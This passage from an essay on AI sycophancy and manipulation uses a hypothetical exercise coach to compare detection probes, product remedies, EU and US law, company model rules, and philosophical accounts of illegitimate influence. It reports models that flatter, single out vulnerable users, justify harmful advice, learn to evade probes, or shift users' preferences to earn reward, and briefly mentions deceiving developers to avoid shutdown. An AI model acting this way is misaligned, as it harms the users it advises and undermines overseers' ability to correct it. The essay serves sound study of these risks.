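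Removing flattering examples from the data might not be enough either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can pick up sycophancy from another model through training data that looks neutral. A company that uses an older, flattering assistant to write examples for a new one should therefore test the new one for flattery, even if the examples contain none.

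### Detecting sycophancy inside the model

Researchers can also look for sycophancy in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. They often use a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who used a probe to find signs of sycophancy in a reward model and adjusted its scores. Choosing replies by the adjusted scores reduced sycophancy in several open models. *A Few Bad Neurons* itself locates features linked to sycophancy inside the assistant and uses them to retrain it.

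In principle, a probe could catch an omission that looks harmless in a transcript, but it may detect the wrong thing. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* cites evidence that agreement and flattery correspond to separate patterns, so a probe for agreement could miss a coach that mostly flatters. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that giving in to pressure and learning from evidence rely on many of the same components, so suppressing one can damage the other. Their attempt to separate the two produced only modest gains that varied between models.

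Probes also require access to the model's internals, which an outside assessor rarely has. If developers train the coach until the probe stops firing, they may teach it to flatter in a way the probe doesn't detect. They would notice this only if they kept a separate test, such as the doctor's scores, out of training.

### Changing the product

Gabriel and colleagues propose changes to the product for each of the six mechanisms of influence in their chapter. They discuss drawbacks mainly for memory, but the other changes have drawbacks too.

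| Measure | What it is meant to do | What users may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Less first-person language, such as "I feel" | Stop people trusting the assistant as they would a friend | Warmth that helps some people keep going |
| Limits on memory and personalisation | Reduce familiarity | Advice that takes an old injury into account |
| Links to sources | Let users check claims | Short, simple answers |
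| Reminders to take a break | Reduce overuse and over-reliance | Uninterrupted help |
| Stated goals, including what the developer gains | Show when the assistant is trying to influence the user | Simplicity, if the notices become long |
| Age limits with identity checks | Keep vulnerable people away from risky features | Privacy, and access for young people who would benefit |

Several of these measures would miss the coach's main fault, which is that it doesn't mention a risk. Source links only help users check what an assistant does say. A memory limit might make things worse, because a coach that forgets last week's injury can't warn about it. But memory also helped the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment single out vulnerable users. A reasonable compromise might be to let the coach remember injuries but not signs of loneliness or low self-esteem.

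Gabriel and colleagues also suggest monitoring conversations for signs of vulnerability, such as mentions of self-harm, and referring those users to sources of help. A model could use the same signals to choose whom to exploit, so the monitoring system should probably be separate from the model rewarded in training for pleasing people.

Making an assistant less human-like doesn't always improve it. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI tutor whose friendliness encourages young people to work on their calculus without misleading them about what it is. A company could compare two versions of its assistant to see whether the less human-like one reduces misplaced trust or only makes people give up sooner.

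Klenk's indifference account leads to a more demanding rule, that designers should choose each means of influence because it reveals reasons to the user. The coach's designers would go through its praise, reminders and charts and ask what they would have built if they had only wanted to show users their reasons for training or resting. They would probably keep a chart of how the knee has responded to past runs and drop a message saying "Don't break your streak!"

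If applied strictly, the rule would also stop an assistant from cheering on a tired runner who has asked for it. Gabriel and colleagues think it is acceptable for assistants to use some non-rational techniques, such as commitments made in advance, to help people reach long-term goals. Klenk leaves open whether people can legitimately choose a health assistant that manipulates them. Perhaps the rule should apply only to advice, and users could turn on encouragement separately.

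A company can also nominally satisfy the rule by attaching reasons to whatever already works. One of Gabriel and colleagues' suggestions, that the assistant give a plausible rationale for its recommendations, makes this easy. The trained models in Williams and colleagues' experiment readily produced justifications for harmful advice that appealed to the user's well-being. A better check is whether the feature stops when the reasons for it no longer apply, for example whether the coach stops urging a run once the user is injured.

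### Protecting the user from outside

Tarsney wants to protect people from misleading AI even when its makers don't cooperate much. He counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move someone away from the choice they would endorse with all the available relevant information and enough time to think. His two safeguards are meant to bring people closer to having that information and time.

The first safeguard is disclosure. AI-generated content would come with the exact model that produced it, the prompt, and the full unedited output, perhaps through a code that readers can scan. Readers could then look up the model's record, check whether someone prompted it to mislead, and see whether the output was quoted selectively.

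Disclosing the prompt would have exposed the hidden sales goals in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, but it would reveal little about the exercise coach, because nobody told it to praise injured users. Its prompt might say only "help people plan their workouts", and the cause would be in its training. Full disclosure could also reveal private information that a user had typed. Enforcement is difficult too. Tarsney doubts that a few sentences can carry a hidden watermark with this much information, and thinks companies' own records are a more promising way to catch violations, though those records don't help if anyone can run a powerful model at home.

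The second safeguard is a defensive system, a separate AI that checks statements and adds missing context. It might add a note under the coach's praise saying that running on an injured knee can make the injury worse. Tarsney suggests training such a system by rewarding notes that move people towards the conclusions they reach after a long investigation, or by having people score the notes after researching the subject themselves. Governments could require these systems, companies could adopt them voluntarily, or non-profits could offer them as browser plugins.

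Tarsney calls this approach "minimal paternalism" because it answers misleading speech with more speech instead of banning it. It still requires trust in whoever trains the checker, and he would make checkers compulsory only with very strong assurances of political neutrality. The checker also has to be accurate, or it will add errors.

The checker could add too many notes even if most of its decisions were right. Suppose 50 of the coach's 1,000 replies leave out a serious risk. A checker that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other replies adds 45 useful notes and 95 unnecessary ones. With about two thirds of the notes unnecessary, users might stop reading them.

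In the DISARM experiment, warnings and labels reduced a manipulative model's effect on beliefs by 78%, which shows how much outside help could achieve. But Smith and colleagues took the labels from the manipulative model's own plan, which an outside checker couldn't see. Tarsney's checker wouldn't need the plan, because it doesn't have to identify a tactic or a motive. It can add the fact about knees whether the coach was manipulating the user or was careless.

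### The burden on users

Klenk worries that defining manipulation as hidden influence shifts the burden of fighting it from the people responsible for it to the people they influence, who have to learn to spot it. The objection applies most directly to user education, which Gabriel and colleagues recommend, but it also applies to warnings and labels.

Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure people enough to stay in a conversation they should leave. The DISARM results give this worry some support. Among people who got the warning and labels, about 40% of all messages, including those sent before the warning appeared, contained no pushback, and fewer than one in twenty challenged the model's motives. People who went along with the model more often tended to move further towards its aim. The warnings reduced trust in the model's intentions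 more than they reduced people's intention to follow its advice.

But the objection is a reason not to rely on users alone, and they should still be informed. A hospital that tells patients how to recognise an infection still has to clean its instruments. Remedies also vary greatly in how much work they create for users. After a course on manipulation, the injured user still has to detect what the coach is doing, whereas with a note about the knee they only have to read a sentence, because someone else has done the checking.

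Manzini and colleagues similarly argue that trust needs evidence from an assistant's design, the company's practices and outside oversight, because users often can't find out what the assistant optimises for and its developer's wish for profit may conflict with their interests. On this view, a warning is acceptable if the company still has to fix the coach, but Klenk's objection succeeds if the company answers complaints by saying that it warned users.

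### Three remedies for the coach

Suppose the company tries one remedy of each kind on the injured user who plans to run every day.

| Remedy | What the user sees | What stays the same | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sports doctor's scores replace ratings and time spent | A warning about the knee, perhaps with praise for the user's discipline | How much the user relies on the coach | Warnings are missing for injuries the doctor rarely scored |
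| Impersonal wording, stated goals and break reminders | "Excellent plan" instead of "I love your plan", and a notice that the company rewards engagement | The reward for praise | Injured users get as much praise, and train as often, as before |
| An independent checker adds missing risks | The original praise with a note about the knee | The coach's training | Users who see the note train as often as those who don't |

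An ethicist might propose the second remedy, but it leaves the incentive in place. If "Excellent plan" still gets better ratings than a warning, further training will make such praise more common, however impersonal it sounds. The notice about engagement gives users a reason to be careful but doesn't improve the advice.

The doctor's scores, a typical alignment remedy, address the incentive but not the user's dependence. The user might consult the coach before every run and stop seeing a physiotherapist, and the new reward would not penalize this. Dependence could even grow, because good advice earns trust. If the company later brought back the reward for time spent, it would have a more trusting user to exploit.

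The remedies proposed in AI ethics and alignment research overlap. Gabriel and colleagues' chapter also recommends analysing incentives, studying models' internals and giving raters AI help. Manzini and colleagues' 2024 paper on trust recommends research on safety and alignment as well as studies of how people use assistants. An assessor can combine these proposals without deciding which field is right.

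The company should probably start with the checker, because it can add notes without retraining anything, and then change the reward. It should also have the coach refer injured users to a physiotherapist and find out how many go. If the new reward works, the checker should find fewer and fewer risks to add. If the checker keeps adding the same note about knees, the company is relying on it to mention a risk that the coach should mention.

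## Reading the rules of companies and legislators

The company behind the exercise coach may already be breaking a rule, depending on how the rule defines manipulation. Laws and company policies define it differently. An assessor can compare these rules by asking whether the influence must be intentional, whether it must be hidden, whether it must cause harm, who counts as the manipulator, and whom the rule protects.

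### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead the person to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

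The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "purposefully" as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. On this reading, a system can break the rule without any human intending it to manipulate. The Commission says a system might learn manipulation from examples in its training data, for which it cites Carroll and colleagues, or because manipulation leads to good human feedback, for which it cites alignment research on reward gaming.

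As a result, the word "purposefully" has little effect. The Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge could still give the word more weight. The Commission also makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

The Act doesn't require the influence to be hidden either, unless the technique is subliminal. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. The Act can therefore cover some of the open pressure that the hidden-influence account leaves out.

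An earlier proposal would have followed alignment research more closely. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a response to a draft of the law, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) recommended identifying manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness, three of Carroll and colleagues' four axes. They acknowledged that guilt trips can work on people who recognise them. They also endorsed a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers cases where a person is unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions and beliefs. The Commission's guidelines describe subliminal techniques in almost the same words.

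Franklin and colleagues also wanted the law to protect preferences as well as behaviour, because a system might change what someone wants long before they act on it. An AI coach could spend months teaching a user to admire people who train through pain, and the user might not get injured until the following year. The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions. The European Commission narrows this gap by counting effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and by saying that the harm need not follow quickly.

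A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies even if the person's ability to make an informed decision isn't impaired, because the Commission assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves. The list doesn't include loneliness or the gullibility that Williams and colleagues' models learned to target, so a regulator would have to deal with those under the main ban.

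### Whether the law should require significant harm

The threshold for harm is high. In the European Commission's examples, injuries and serious effects on health count as significant harm, while bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues object to using such a threshold when testing models, though they don't propose changing the law. They point out that the AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, but a developer testing a model before release can observe only its behaviour, not what will happen to users. An attempt to manipulate someone may also wrong them even if it fails (process harm), and small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

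The Act only partly deals with that last problem. Suppose a coach's praise gives 100,000 people two extra days of knee pain each. The European Commission says the number of people affected is relevant, and that short-term harm may count for more if it happens often. But it also says the individual effects should be material and significant in every case. A regulator who takes this literally couldn't reach the threshold by adding up 200,000 days of mild pain.

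The best argument for the threshold is the size of the penalty. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of €70 million. The Commission cites the severity of these fines as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Without a threshold, regulators would also have to decide whether an assistant's jokes or emotional stories impair anyone's reasoning, and philosophers haven't agreed on how to decide that.

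Other laws can deal with some lesser harms. EU consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction, and the authorities needn't prove that anyone's behaviour changed. This may not help the injured user, though, because going for a run isn't a transaction. Consumer law would be more relevant if the praise also persuaded the user to keep paying for the coach.

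A significant-harm threshold therefore seems reasonable for a ban with such heavy fines. It would be a poor standard for a developer's own tests, because by the time a company can show that its coach has caused serious injuries, it is too late to prevent them.

### Manipulation on a large scale

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its chapter on safety and security lists harmful manipulation as one of the four most serious risks from these models, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control over the models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The chapter describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

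The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Including persuasion is surprising, since most ethicists define manipulation partly by contrast with rational persuasion, but it makes more sense in a rule about capabilities. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can change political opinions by supplying large numbers of claims, and a developer worried about an election would want to know this even if most of the claims were true.

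The Code's definition is wider than Article 5 in covering beliefs as well as behaviour, but much narrower in whom it protects. An injured runner is neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker, so the definition would not cover misleading one runner, though it might cover a model that could mislead millions of them.

The Code also separates manipulation from some of the cases that worry alignment researchers most. A model that deceives its developers to avoid being shut down would come under "loss of control", which includes risks from deception and misaligned goals. The Code separately lists a tendency to manipulate or deceive among the model propensities that can be sources of risk. Developers who follow the Code therefore have to consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

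Companies that have signed the Code still have to decide what to test. A taskforce of these companies has discussed how to define realistic scenarios involving chatbots, apps and widely distributed AI-generated content, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

### Consumer protection in the United States

In the United States, officials have mostly used general consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its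 benefits don't outweigh that injury.

In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency wanted information about possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). None of these categories is specifically about manipulation or sycophancy, but the marketing materials may be the most relevant, because the FTC could compare what a company told customers about its assistant with how the assistant behaved.

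The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). An inquiry does not establish that either company broke the law.

State officials have targeted sycophancy more directly. A group of attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies to express serious concerns about sycophantic outputs, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General. Eight states then sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied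 that it focuses on safety and has built protections such as parental controls and break reminders.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. PPC Land's account of the complaint, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, describes sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o. OpenAI said its training changes had produced more flattery than it intended. Both could be partly right, since a company can deliberately reward a model for winning users' approval without wanting everything that users approve of.

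Some states also have laws written for AI. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 has a section headed "manipulation of human behavior", which prohibits developing or deploying a system that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The section covers only these aims and requires intent, so it almost certainly doesn't apply to the exercise coach. California's law on companion chatbots relies more on disclosure. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind children to take breaks. Neither requirement would make a company warn an injured user that running could damage their knee.

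### What AI companies require of their own models

AI companies publish two kinds of rules relevant to manipulation. Some describe how a model should behave in conversation, and others list the dangerous capabilities the company will test for. Companies revise both often, so an assessor should use the version in force when the assistant gave its advice.

The rule on manipulation in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution concerns conduct. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and to appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This is close to the philosophical accounts based on reason, and it sensibly permits frightening but truthful health warnings. Influence doesn't have to be hidden to count as manipulation, but Claude should take it as a warning sign if it wouldn't be comfortable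 telling the person how it is influencing them.

The constitution separately discourages Claude from flattering people and from encouraging them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Anthropic can therefore train Claude to avoid sycophancy without first deciding whether sycophancy is manipulation.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec connect manipulation with having an agenda. The assistant shouldn't steer users towards its own aims, or aims someone else has given it, by means such as hiding or selectively emphasising relevant facts. This resembles the alignment concern about systems that pursue the wrong objective, though ethicists would recognise the methods it rules out. The rule clearly covers the hidden sales goals in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Whether it covers a coach that flatters people out of habit is less clear, but the Model Spec has a separate rule against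 sycophancy.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets rules about capabilities. Since September 2025, it has included a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe, large-scale harm. Akbulut and colleagues' studies of Gemini 3 Pro expand on tests the company ran under this framework. Google DeepMind classifies the threshold as a misuse risk and treats misaligned models separately. The EU's Code of Practice similarly lists manipulation and loss of control as separate risks.

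OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, but the April 2025 version dropped that category. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, including the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures can stop particular harmful uses, but unlike a capability threshold, they don't require the company to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

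### The answers compared

| Rule | Intent needed? | Must it be hidden? | Harm needed? | Who manipulates? | Who is protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, main ban | No, on the Commission's reading | Only if subliminal | Yes: significant, and caused or reasonably likely | The AI system can, but companies are liable | Anyone, including third parties |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear: the distortion must be "strategic" | No, but hidden influence is a particular concern | A risk of large-scale harm | People using a model, or possibly the model | Large populations and high-stakes decision-makers |
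| FTC policy on deception | No | It must be likely to mislead | No, if it could affect a choice | The company | Consumers acting reasonably |
| Texas law | Yes | No | No, the aim is enough | The developer or deployer | Anyone |
| Anthropic's constitution | No explicit test | No, but concealment is a warning sign | No | Claude | People Claude tries to influence |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | An agenda, which may be someone else's | No, but hiding facts is one method | No | The assistant | Users |
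| Google DeepMind's framework | No explicit test | No | Yes: severe and large-scale | Someone misusing the model | Society, in high-stakes situations |

Many of these differences come from what the rules are for. A regulator who imposes a fine has to prove something about a product, and evidence of injury is easier to defend in court than a theory of rational agency. A developer shaping a model's conduct can set a stricter standard because nobody is punished when the model fails to meet it. A capability threshold has to identify a few very dangerous models, so it doesn't need to cover most everyday flattery.

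Anthropic's constitution follows the ethics definitions most closely. The Code of Practice and Google DeepMind's framework are closer to AI safety concerns, though they focus on what people could do with a model and leave many classic alignment problems to other categories. Article 5 combines the two approaches most clearly. The European Commission justifies the ban by appealing to autonomy and dignity, takes its test for distorted decisions from consumer law, and uses alignment research to explain how a machine can manipulate without a human manipulator.

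### The coach under two of the rules

The European Commission's guidelines give an example very close to the exercise coach, in which a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water, with a risk of heart attacks. The Commission says the ban would cover this chatbot even if its provider intended none of it.

The exercise coach is a harder case because the injured user had already planned to train. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, reinforcing an existing plan can be manipulation. Article 5 covers only decisions that the person would not otherwise have taken, so it matters whether the user was wavering. A regulator could look for evidence in a trial. If 40 of 100 injured users trained after reading the praise, but only 20 of 100 similar users trained after reading a warning, the missing warning probably changed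 some users' decisions.

The regulator would also have to show that the coach used a manipulative or deceptive technique. Leaving out the risk might qualify, since the Commission draws on consumer law, under which a company can mislead people even with accurate information by presenting it in a distorting way. The likely injury would matter too, because torn cartilage would probably count as significant harm and a knee that aches for two days probably wouldn't. The company might argue that the behaviour was incidental. That argument would be much stronger if the company had tested the coach for missing warnings than if it had noticed that ratings favoured praise and done nothing.

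Now suppose the coach runs on Claude and Anthropic's constitution applies. Under the constitution, Claude should volunteer useful information and avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis, so praise that omits the risk is a failure whether or not the user gets hurt. Establishing that failure requires neither a trial nor a medical examination. The reply is also manipulative only if it exploits the user's wish for approval, but the coach should have mentioned the risk either way.

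An AI assistant can violate the constitution more easily than Article 5, but a user harmed by the violation has less recourse. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. Anthropic uses the constitution mainly to guide how it trains its models, and Claude is still sometimes sycophantic after that training when people ask for personal guidance.

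## Deciding what makes influence illegitimate

An assessor can apply a company's rule against manipulation without knowing why manipulation is wrong, but can't judge whether the rule is good without knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative (identification) from the question of when and why manipulation is immoral (evaluation). The answer to each question limits the answers available to the other. For example, someone who defines manipulation as everything between rational persuasion and coercion, and thinks it is always wrong, must conclude that only rational persuasion is ever legitimate.

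Much manipulation involves lying, which most people consider wrong. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle asks what is wrong with manipulation that doesn't. He gives the example of B. F. Skinner, a psychologist famous for training animals with rewards. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon he was lecturing from the hallway. Nobody lied to Skinner or injured him, but he might understandably object.

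### Five arguments

Each argument in the table combines a moral premise with a premise about what manipulation does. If both are true, manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, meaning it is wrong unless something outweighs it.

| Argument | Moral premise | Premise about manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | One should influence people's choices through their own reasoning | It gets round that reasoning or misuses it |
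| Interests | One should not set back people's legitimate interests | It leaves them worse off, or is likely to |
| Endorsement | One should not lead people away from what they would approve of if well informed | It leads them away from this |
| Power | The stronger party in a relationship should not use its position to steer the weaker one for its own ends | It uses knowledge, trust or dependence that the other person can't match |
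| Control | People must be able to judge AI systems accurately in order to correct them | It distorts those judgements |

The respect argument fits Skinner's case best, because his students worked on his habits without giving him a reason to move. According to an article abstract in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), most philosophers think they can explain why manipulation is wrong without mentioning any other wrong, and the standard explanation appeals to practical reasoning. Gabriel and colleagues link respect to Kant's principle that one should never treat people merely as means. On one reading, this forbids treating them in ways they couldn't possibly consent to. The common assumption that manipulation undermines autonomy is less secure. Klenk noted in 2024 that empirical research had not yet confirmed it.

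Harm is easier to observe, and the interests argument explains why an AI exercise coach that gets someone injured is worse than Skinner's students. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with a failed attempt at manipulation, and it seems to imply that good advice is illegitimate if it happens to turn out badly.

According to the power argument, whether influence is illegitimate depends on the relationship between the two parties. Gabriel and colleagues point out that people usually accept advertising from a company but might not accept the same tactics from a friend or therapist, and that someone in a weak position may make choices just to stay in favour with someone stronger. A user who tells an assistant about their health and worries is in a weaker position than a shopper reading a poster. But a good physiotherapist has power over patients too, so the argument needs an account of when using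 power is unfair. The argument may also make the wrong of manipulation depend on another wrong, such as a breach of trust.

The argument that manipulation is illegitimate because it reduces human control comes mainly from alignment research. A footnote in Gabriel and colleagues' chapter on influence describes a poorly aligned system that gains reward by manipulating its user, which reduces human control. This argument explains why manipulation is dangerous, but not why it wrongs the person being manipulated. A software bug that reversed people's ratings would also reduce human control, but it wouldn't wrong the people who gave them.

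### Tarsney's test

Tarsney gives the most developed version of the endorsement argument. He proposes it as a standard for AI only, because he thinks AI-generated statements should meet stricter standards than human ones. People tolerate mild deception from each other, such as a car maker advertising a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Such deception does limited damage because people expect it and human abilities are roughly equal. Tarsney doubts that these limits will hold for AI, which can write personal messages to millions of people and may become far more persuasive. People may also trust AI as blindly as he trusts his navigation app, which could easily send him past particular billboards.

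Tarsney's standard doesn't mention mental states, partly because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. The people who build or use them may not intend to mislead anyone either. For example, a political campaign could send AI-written messages containing falsehoods that nobody on its staff knows about. But his main reason is the practical one that a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous regardless of its mental states.

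Tarsney also wants to avoid paternalism, so he doesn't define a statement as manipulative when it leads people to act against their own good. That definition would allow an assistant to exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get people moving, or hide a vaccine's side effects to promote justified confidence in vaccines. Someone would also have to decide what is good for people, so AI systems would end up promoting the values of developers or regulators. Tarsney takes no position on paternalism in general and only opposes it from AI, at least for the foreseeable future.

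He therefore compares what people do with what they would endorse themselves. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question or choice if

- someone has presented them with all the available information that is relevant to it, and
- they have had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity, for instance on the public internet. The conditions are only semi-ideal because the person may still misunderstand the information or reason badly. Tarsney keeps the conditions this modest so that researchers could put people in them, or come close.

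A statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs about a question further from those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to move their behaviour in a choice further from what they would endorse in those conditions. To "endorse" a belief or behaviour means to approve of it for their actual situation. For example, a fully informed person has no need to see a doctor about their knee, but may think that their less informed self should.

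Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that running will make their knee worse, but would say 70% in semi-ideal conditions. Praise that lowers their estimate to 40% is deceptive because it moves them further from 70%. A scare story that raises it to 95% is also deceptive, because it leaves them 25 points away instead of 10. A calm warning that raises it to 72% is not deceptive, because it leaves them only 2 points away.

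If this user had already decided to run and runs after the praise, the coach has deceived them about the risk but has not manipulated their choice, because the choice hasn't changed. The praise could still be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

A narrower standard would forbid only false statements. Tarsney discusses a similar proposal by Evans and colleagues, in which AI systems avoid statements they should have recognised as probably false. Users can also ask whether a day's research would change their minds. Tarsney replies that people who read an advertisement usually can't ask it questions, and that unwary users won't think to ask.

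Tarsney's own test also has a gap, because it depends only on the outcome of an influence. Suppose the user would choose to rest if well informed, and the coach shames them into resting. By this test the coach hasn't manipulated them, and if the shame leaves them with no false beliefs, it hasn't deceived them either. The test therefore allows some paternalistic methods, even though it rules out paternalistic aims. Tarsney focuses on outcomes because a trustworthy assistant might also bypass deliberation, when users simply follow its good advice. This is a fair point about trust, but it doesn't justify shaming users.

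### Who chooses the information

Nobody could read all the available information about knee injuries, so someone has to decide what to include, such as whether to include stories from runners who recovered without resting. These decisions reintroduce some of the controversial judgement that Tarsney wanted to avoid.

The way information is presented can also affect what people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Time to think might remove this difference, but if it didn't, there would be no single choice that these patients would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. A doctor can give both figures but has to give one first, and the order may also affect the choice.

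One possible fix is to count a statement as manipulative only if it leads people away from what they would endorse after *every* fair presentation. Suppose 70% of injured users would rest if given no advice. Among well-informed users, 80% choose to rest if they read about the risks first and 60% if they read about the benefits first.

| After the coach's reply | Compared with 80% | Compared with 60% | Verdict |
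|---|---|---|---|
| 30% rest | Further away | Further away | Manipulative |
| 64% rest | Further away | Closer | None |

The repaired test would catch only strong influence. Someone would still have to decide which presentations are fair, but mistakes would matter less because adding a doubtful one to the list can only make the test more conservative.

Users who reason badly pose a harder problem for Tarsney's definitions. A user who distrusts doctors might read everything on the subject and still conclude that running heals injured knees. If a truthful warning then persuaded them to rest, the definitions would count it as both deceptive and manipulative for that user. Tarsney could accept this result to avoid letting developers decide what people ought to believe, but a regulator would probably find it hard to defend.

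### When an assistant changes what people want

The test also assumes that a person judges influence from a fairly stable point of view, but an assistant they use every day might change that point of view. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. She now approves of the assistant's influence, though it might have horrified her at the start.

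Alignment methods usually represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function, a rule that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues instead use a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ, so the same person may score the same event differently at different times.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one +100. Leaving Bob alone scores 0, so showing him the theories breaks even after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them therefore does best by converting him, although he didn't want this. They also prove a more general result for a simplified setting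 with two states of mind and one irreversible change. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change them.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count.

| Rule | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
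| Final | The person's at the end | Allows any influence that people end up approving of |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences, and may still change the person |
| Natural shifts | Those of the person they would have become without the system | Can't help people develop better than they would have alone, and may still encourage bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often leaves the system little to do |
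| Myopic | The person's now, ignoring the future | Allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of one "correct" state of mind | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

The last rule is their own proposal. It allows a way of behaving only if

EU_θ(behaviour) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

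where EU_θ is the total score that a person in state of mind θ would be expected to give. Among the behaviours that pass, the system picks one that no other improves on for some states of mind without being worse for others. This protects Bob, because his original self would object to the conspiracy theories. But doing nothing is then the only option left, and a coach that did nothing would be useless.

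Applying Tarsney's test requires the same choice between a user's current and earlier values. Suppose a coach has spent a year teaching a user to admire people who train through pain. Even with full information and plenty of time to think, the user may now endorse running on an injured knee, so any further praise would pass the test. An assessor could instead ask what the user would have endorsed a year ago, but would then have to ignore any good reasons the user has since found for changing their mind.

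Another option is to ask people beforehand whether they would like to change in this way. That won't always work because, as Gabriel and colleagues explain, some choices are transformative. People who become parents, for example, learn things they couldn't have known beforehand, which changes their values. *Optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers defining people's preferences as what they would have been without the AI's influence, but notes that it isn't clear how to do this. An assistant might also change what its users count as manipulation. Klenk thinks designers should not completely revise their theory of manipulation to match.

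Carroll and colleagues also show why mathematics alone can't determine which influence is legitimate. The same influence can look desirable if Bob's numbers stay the same but the story changes. Suppose the system plays him opera, which he hates the first time and then loves for the rest of his life. Far fewer people would object to this. Explaining the difference requires a view about which changes are legitimate. The respect argument provides one by favouring changes that come about through reasons, but few people come to love opera because of an argument.

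### Three cases that divide the arguments

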